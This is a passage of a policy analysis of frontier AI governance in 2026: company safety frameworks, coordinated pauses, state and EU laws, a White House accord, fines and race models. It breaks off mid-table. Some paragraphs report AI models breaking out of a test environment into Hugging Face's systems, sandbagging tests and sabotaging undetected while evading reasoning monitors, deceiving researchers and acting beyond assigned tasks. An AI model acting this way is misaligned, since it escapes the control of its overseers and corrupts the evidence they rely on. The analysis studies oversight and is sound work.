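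Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. Under the policy then in force, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It conceded that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

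No threshold triggered the best-known restricted release. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and kept the model off general release. No if-then commitment in Anthropic's policy required this, because the February rewrite had removed the policy's references to cyber operations. The case is a good example of a framework failing to cover the next danger, and of a developer acting sensibly even though the framework didn't require it.

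The US government imposed some later restrictions, so these are not evidence that companies keep their own promises. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6 and limit what different groups of users could access.

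OpenAI's pauses are better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Several outside experts thought the breach might already have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this.

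The formal threshold applied to a different model, Astra. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI said in the same report that its safeguards were now sufficient, and it released Astra two days later.

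This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. When OpenAI couldn't rule out the danger, it put safeguards in place before releasing the model. But OpenAI ran the process itself and decided both that the model was dangerous and that the protections were good enough.

One of those protections is also getting weaker. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found this mostly when it had told the model to try, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next, so a commitment should require the developer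 to retest it on each new model.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Most thresholds measure what a model can do, but the problem here was how it behaved, so a good framework needs conditions on both capability and behaviour.

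### Anthropic's changed promise to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and wrote then that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise.

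Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as having security strong enough to resist theft by well-resourced states. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is not clearly ahead and a competitor at that level cannot make such an argument.

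The new version adds more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. A public "roadmap" sets non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of them, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. In November the company activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

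Many critics concluded that companies relax safety commitments as soon as they become burdensome. One critic, commenting online on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider such promises worthless.

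*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related complaint about the whole industry and proposes that developers honour the commitments they would have written in 2020. At that time, many people would have asked for a pause if an AI behaved deceptively or broke out of containment in a toy example. AI models have since done these things or come close, and nobody stopped. The proposal is a useful check on standards that slip a little at a time, but nobody can say for certain what companies would have written in 2020, and some early thresholds deserved to change. For example, in 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen called for them.

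Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others carry on, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission would bring enormous burdens.

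In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund add that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any disclosure.

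Anthropic's changes support the critics, although the argument about competition is serious. The company kept the protections it had already built but withdrew or softened the promises that would have been most burdensome in future. It also replaced the research threshold just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below that threshold. Another company in the same position would probably do something similar. An outside body therefore needs the power to enforce or relax commitments, and those commitments need to bind competitors too.

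### Stopping together

Alaga and Schuett worked out how competitors might do this in 2023. The scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with similar models. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
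3. The other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a shared auditor, and they pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards meet an agreed safety threshold.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or the law. If it relied on an auditor, each developer's contract would let the auditor alert the other developers. This might ease the main legal difficulty, which is that competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as collusion.

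Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models are "similar", and these would be the hardest parts to agree on. If the companies had adopted the scheme before April 2026 and counted Mythos Preview's hacking abilities as a failure, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had to pause development of their comparable models. In fact, development continued, and OpenAI had a model at its own Critical threshold within five months.

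Anthropic revived the idea in June 2026, when it called for a way to slow or pause frontier development, one that companies could verify. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. The company conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but thought this would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

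On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the text. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not ask for a pause. That request made it easier for rivals to sign but committed none of them to anything.

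In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down now because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a more capable group of AI agents behaving as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once and has since begun working with them. The evaluators fill the largest gap in the earlier promises, since a pause means little if rivals can't verify it.

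On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

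These are more specific than anything in the July statement, but they are small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

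### Capture, sincerity and China

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the company. Large developers can pay for evaluators and withstand long delays more easily than newcomers can, and an agreed slowdown would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei even presents companies' ability to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as a benefit. These concerns are good reasons to let a public body set the limits and to exempt small developers, but they don't show that the limits are unnecessary.

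Others doubt that the companies mean it. The Next Web observes that a company that asks the industry to agree on when to stop will keep building in the meantime. Anthropic's share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected much sacrifice. But delaying a new model by six weeks is a real sacrifice in a close race, and so is letting outsiders watch the work. Motives matter less if a commitment is specific enough to check. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check whether it had kept to the 14 days, which nobody could do for a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

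The objection about China is harder to answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown at home would give up the lead. Chinese models with published weights are closing the gap. Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as the lead allows and keeping the export controls that protect it. The September essay estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

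Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. An agreement among American companies might provide a year or two, but a decade would require an agreement that includes China.

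## Deciding how much to put into law

A company can drop a promise in its own safety framework whenever it likes. Legislators deciding whether to require more have four main options. From lightest to strictest, they can accept a voluntary pledge, require companies to disclose what they do, require safeguards but leave the details to a code of practice, or forbid a model's release until someone outside the company approves it. The stricter options protect people better if the tests behind them work, but do more damage if the tests are wrong.

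### A voluntary pledge

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that hack into other systems.
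2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before the company has set the standards they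 are supposed to check.

The main advantage of a pledge is speed. The companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing, while the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act. If a control isn't working, engineers can also change it without waiting for a legislature. And the signatories accepted that the government might eventually turn the measures into law, so the accord could serve as a way to test them first.

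But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. It also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Many developers made similar commitments to the White House in 2023, and most later published little or no evidence that they were protecting their model weights as promised. The signatories disagree about how much this accord achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

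### Required disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses national and international standards, which thresholds it has set for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks it finds, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model.

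The law covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It applies when an AI model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime with little human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the think tank CSIS, finds that they differ on outside checks. Illinois requires developers to use a third party. Legislators in California and New York removed such a requirement from their bills, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used one. New York also lacks the whistleblower protections that most of the other frameworks have, and the states set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

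Supporters call the Californian approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the state has several ways to check their claims. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use in-house. The law protects employees who report a serious danger. A company can be fined for making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own safety framework.

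This leaves a gap, because nobody outside the company has to test the model. A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step and note that it has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. But they think California needs to build up its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The shortage of evaluators seems the most serious problem, since without them the state mostly has to trust the companies. Some people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the emergency office itself, so its assessment is informed but not detached.

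*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the usually pro-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a less persuasive one against requiring a company to have an outsider do the testing.

### Required safeguards with a code of practice

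The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce certain risks whether or not they have promised to. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

The act says little about how to do this. The details are in a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, governments and civil society. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for GPAI*, led the work on its safety and security chapter. A company that signs the chapter takes roughly these steps:

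1. It writes a safety framework and sends it to the European Commission's AI Office.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. It always has to consider four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with risk levels that it defined beforehand. Independent evaluators test it too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.
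4. It adds safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. If it can't get that far, it must not go ahead with the release.
5. It sends the AI Office a report explaining this judgment, normally by the day it puts the model on the European market.
6. It keeps monitoring the model and updates the report when something important changes.

Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the Code, and those that don't sign it have to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines.

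This arrangement keeps the duty in the law and the technical detail in a document that is easier to change. According to CSIS, the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any US state does. This breadth means a small staff of specialists must divide its time between very different problems. The developer still makes the first decision about what risk is acceptable, and the Commission can probably overrule it only after the model is on sale.

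### Approval before release

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 and called for stricter ones in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities changed this by showing that at least one severe risk had arrived.

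The essay proposes treating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators.

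The comparison with aviation is useful, but it makes AI testing look more mature than it is. Engineers know a lot about why aircraft fail, yet safety still depends on who checks the aircraft. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. AI evaluators have less experience, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

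Choosing a compute threshold is also awkward for Anthropic, because the familiar figure of 10^26 operations would exempt most of its own recent models.

So far the federal government has adopted a much weaker version. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order cut this to 30 after industry pushback. In Congress, opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board and a 45-day access rule.

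The difference between these periods matters more as progress speeds up. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 21% in 30 days, 33% in 45 days and 77% in 90 days. A company held up for 90 days would be selling a model well behind the newest ones in its laboratory. But evaluators would gain time for slower tests, such as trials with human novices, which can't always fit into a month.

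The government can already block models without an approval law, though more crudely. On June 12, it used export controls to cut off access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who wasn't a US citizen, according to CSIS. Without an approval law, the government may still veto models under a law written for other purposes, with no agreed tests or clear way to appeal, though opponents of an approval law sometimes assume there would be no veto at all.

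### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, falls between disclosure and approval. It proposes that Congress make the common parts of the three state laws national and require an annual outside audit of every large frontier developer. Congress would also give permanent legal status and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

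CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish both the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let Congress reduce a mandatory evaluation to a formality by underfunding or understaffing CAISI.

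The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for relying on measurements that don't exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and CAISI would develop them with the companies it was measuring. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although the evaluations and liability rules depend on it. The critique cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, for which officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. These objections apply equally to Amodei's proposal, where a wrong measurement could stop a company from selling a product.

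The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, argues in a passage quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* that frontier development is plainly interstate commerce and should fall under a single federal law. A company that trains one model for the whole country gains little from three slightly different reports. But if Congress overrode the state laws as soon as it passed the federal one, and CAISI took two years to get ready, the country would lose Illinois's outside checks and have no mandatory federal evaluation to replace them. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

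### One model under five regimes

The differences are easiest to see in a hard case. Suppose a developer's tests can't rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival has just launched a similar model, and the developer's executives want to release theirs despite the test results.

| Regime | What the developer must do first | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
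| White House Accord | Nothing by law; it has promised internal controls and an outside audit | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of the risks | The company |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Wait for CAISI's evaluation and publish a response | The company |
| EU AI Act with the Code | Reduce the risk until it judges the rest acceptable, and report to the AI Office | The company at first, then the Commission |
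| Amodei's proposal | Have a third party test the model | The government |

Under SB 53, the result depends on the framework the company wrote earlier. If it promises a specific safeguard before releasing such a model, skipping that safeguard breaks the law. If it promises only "appropriate" measures, the executives can probably go ahead.

### Does disclosure produce the evidence?

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that it gives legislators the facts they need to write better rules later. Amodei's change of position looks like an example, because Anthropic asked for binding tests once there was clear evidence of danger. But it is hard to tell how much the law contributed, because Anthropic was already publishing risk assessments of its models before SB 53 took effect and had commercial and safety reasons to tell people about Mythos. The law probably makes more difference to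 companies that would otherwise publish less.

Companies' public disclosures are also less useful than they could be, because each company chooses its own tests and a legislator can't easily compare two models. Companies may also remove sensitive details. Some of these removals are necessary for safety, but they can leave out important information, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. A better law would let the regulator read the unredacted disclosures and require companies to report a few results in a common format.

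SB 53's compute threshold also exempts efficiently trained models from the law's requirement to publish a report at release. Anthropic tends to publish one anyway, but a less open company with equally efficient methods could choose not to.

Disclosure produces evidence, but mainly evidence that companies have selected. The evidence would be more useful for writing later rules if outside evaluators produced some of it.

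### Can disclosure stop anyone?

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so it is slightly unfair to say of it, as critics say of disclosure laws, that a company can publish a frightening report and release the model the next day. The law also makes companies' frameworks public, so employees, customers and journalists can see which company has promised least.

Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a number that a court could check. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring each commitment to include specifics such as the test, the safeguard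 and the deadline, and by delaying any weaker version by several months.

CSIS finds that the most demanding US state bills failed, while those close to what companies were already doing became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. The laws that passed mostly stop leading companies from weakening their practices and make other companies match them. They are useful, but they do little about a danger that the whole industry is handling badly.

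### When approval makes sense

An approval rule can stop a reckless release, but its value depends on the accuracy of the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 new frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that the tests catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, the regulator would on average stop 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about four in five of the stopped models would be harmless. One dangerous model would still get through for every 200 tested.

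That trade-off could be worthwhile if a mistaken block lasts a few weeks and a missed danger kills thousands of people, but not if a mistaken block lasts years. The first response to a worrying result should therefore be a short delay for more tests and better safeguards, with a longer ban only if those fail. It also makes sense to start with the dangers that evaluators can test best, and cyberattacks and biological weapons are reasonable candidates. The methods for testing loss of control are much weaker, so a formal approval there might mostly give people false confidence.

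An approval rule also has to cover more than release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, so a check just before release would have come too late. Once a company is using a dangerous model for its own research, keeping it from customers removes only part of the risk. Security and monitoring requirements have to begin during training, as they nominally do in the accord's first layer.

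### Large firms and foreign rivals

Opponents of approval rules argue that the rules would entrench the biggest companies. Delay would probably contribute more to this than the cost of the tests. An established company can keep selling its previous model during a 90-day review, while a newcomer whose only model is under review earns nothing.

Secret rules would be worse still. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish the model evaluation framework it was reviewing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The scheme was voluntary, so keeping rules voluntary doesn't rule out favouritism. A fair approval law would require the government to publish its standards, apart from dangerous technical details,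 and to make decisions within a firm time limit. It could also exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier.

A company can't escape a rule about sales just by moving its laboratory, which weakens the other common objection, that strict rules would drive development abroad. The EU's duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and several American companies signed the Code to stay in that market. Companies could instead release models later in Europe or not at all, and Europeans would then lose some of the benefits.

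The concern about Chinese competition is more serious, but its strength depends on what the rule delays. A month's wait before release doesn't stop an American company from training its next model or using the current one in research. It does reduce sales, which leaves less money for later research. A rule that halted training would affect competition with China much more directly.

Neither kind of rule would do much about a capable model that a foreign developer publishes for anyone to download. OpenAI suggests barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. This would give foreign developers who want government business a reason to have their models tested, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the model.

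## Making safety worth the cost to developers

A company that has to finish a safeguard before release may still earn more by skipping it. Economists compare the two choices with a formula that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Let G be the company's gain from skipping or delaying the safeguard, p the probability that a regulator finds out and wins the case, and F the fine. Breaking the rule is then worth G − pF on average, and obeying it is worth zero. A company that cares only about money will obey when

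pF ≥ G

If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to be at least four times the gain.

### Fines and a month of revenue

A developer's accounts give a rough idea of G. Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter works out at $3.3 billion a month (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

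A month's delay costs much less than a month's revenue, because customers keep paying for the older model. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, releasing it a month early would bring in about $567 million in extra revenue. If 15% of that is profit, the same as the company's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, the gain, G, is about $85 million. The true gain is probably between these figures, since extra sales don't require extra researchers.

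Maximum fines vary widely by jurisdiction. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

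For a company growing this fast, the largest possible fine depends heavily on which year's turnover is used. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Fourth-quarter revenue was probably between that $1.4 billion and the $4.7 billion of the following quarter. This would put turnover for 2025 at $4 billion to $7.3 billion and the largest possible fine at $120 million to $220 million. A fine set in 2027 would use turnover for 2026. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, turnover for that year will be about $50 billion, and the largest possible fine will be $1.5 billion.

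The table shows how likely the company must be to get caught before the maximum fine deters it.

| Maximum fine | If G is $85 million | If G is $567 million |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| New York, $3 million for a repeat violation | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| EU, using 2025 turnover, $120–220 million | 39–71% | Cannot deter |
| EU, using 2026 turnover, $1.5 billion | 6% | 38% |

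California would have to prove 85 separate violations to cancel out even the smaller gain. Legislators deliberately set the fines this low. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cut in New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts. The original New York fines would also have been too small.

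A fixed-dollar fine also deters less as the industry grows, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Europe's percentage-based fine rises with revenue, but a year late. Legislators could instead set the fine as a multiple of what the company earned from the model while breaking the rule, with a higher multiple for violations that are harder to detect.

### Reputation, withdrawal and staff

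The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, and can also order it to withdraw a model. If Europe supplied a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a three-month ban on its models there would cost about $3.4 billion in sales, more than twice the largest fine. A credible threat of a ban could deter a company that would treat the fine as a business expense. But a ban also hurts customers, so regulators may hesitate to impose one.

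Customers could themselves punish a careless company by leaving, but there is little sign that they leave over safety. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. Its customers can therefore leave quickly. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter in which it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It might have grown faster without the breach, but customers mostly want a model that works for them, and the danger from a hacking model falls largely on other people.

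Employees may matter more. Anthropic told investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to it. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has to take that risk seriously.

The formula can also underestimate the temptation, because an early release attracts investors and a developer may never recover the sales it loses to safeguards. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Stricter screening would have put roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion at risk, based on first-half revenue alone. Anthropic also warned investors that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

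### The race between developers

How much a company loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013) as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

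A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as

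s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 0.4.

In this model, more teams or more information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, while a team without this information has less reason to. Regulators therefore have reason to be careful about publishing capability results during a close race, although rivals can already learn a good deal from each other's released models.

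Now suppose the law requires every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The second team can no longer undercut the leader by going below that, so the leader can choose 0.7, more than the law requires, and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. If the minimum applied only to the leader, a less careful rival would win.

The model assumes a race that ends with one winner, while real developers release one AI system after another. Han, Pereira and colleagues studied a race with repeated rounds in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) and found that the interests of companies and society conflict only under some conditions. If the danger from skipping safety precautions is small, strict rules mostly delay useful products. If the danger is large enough and falls on the company itself, the company is careful anyway. Regulation helps most between these extremes. Frontier AI may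 need rules even when the danger is very large, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

The same problem appears in ordinary business. Suppose two companies can each release a model now or wait a month for better safeguards. The table gives one company's profit in arbitrary units.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 6 |
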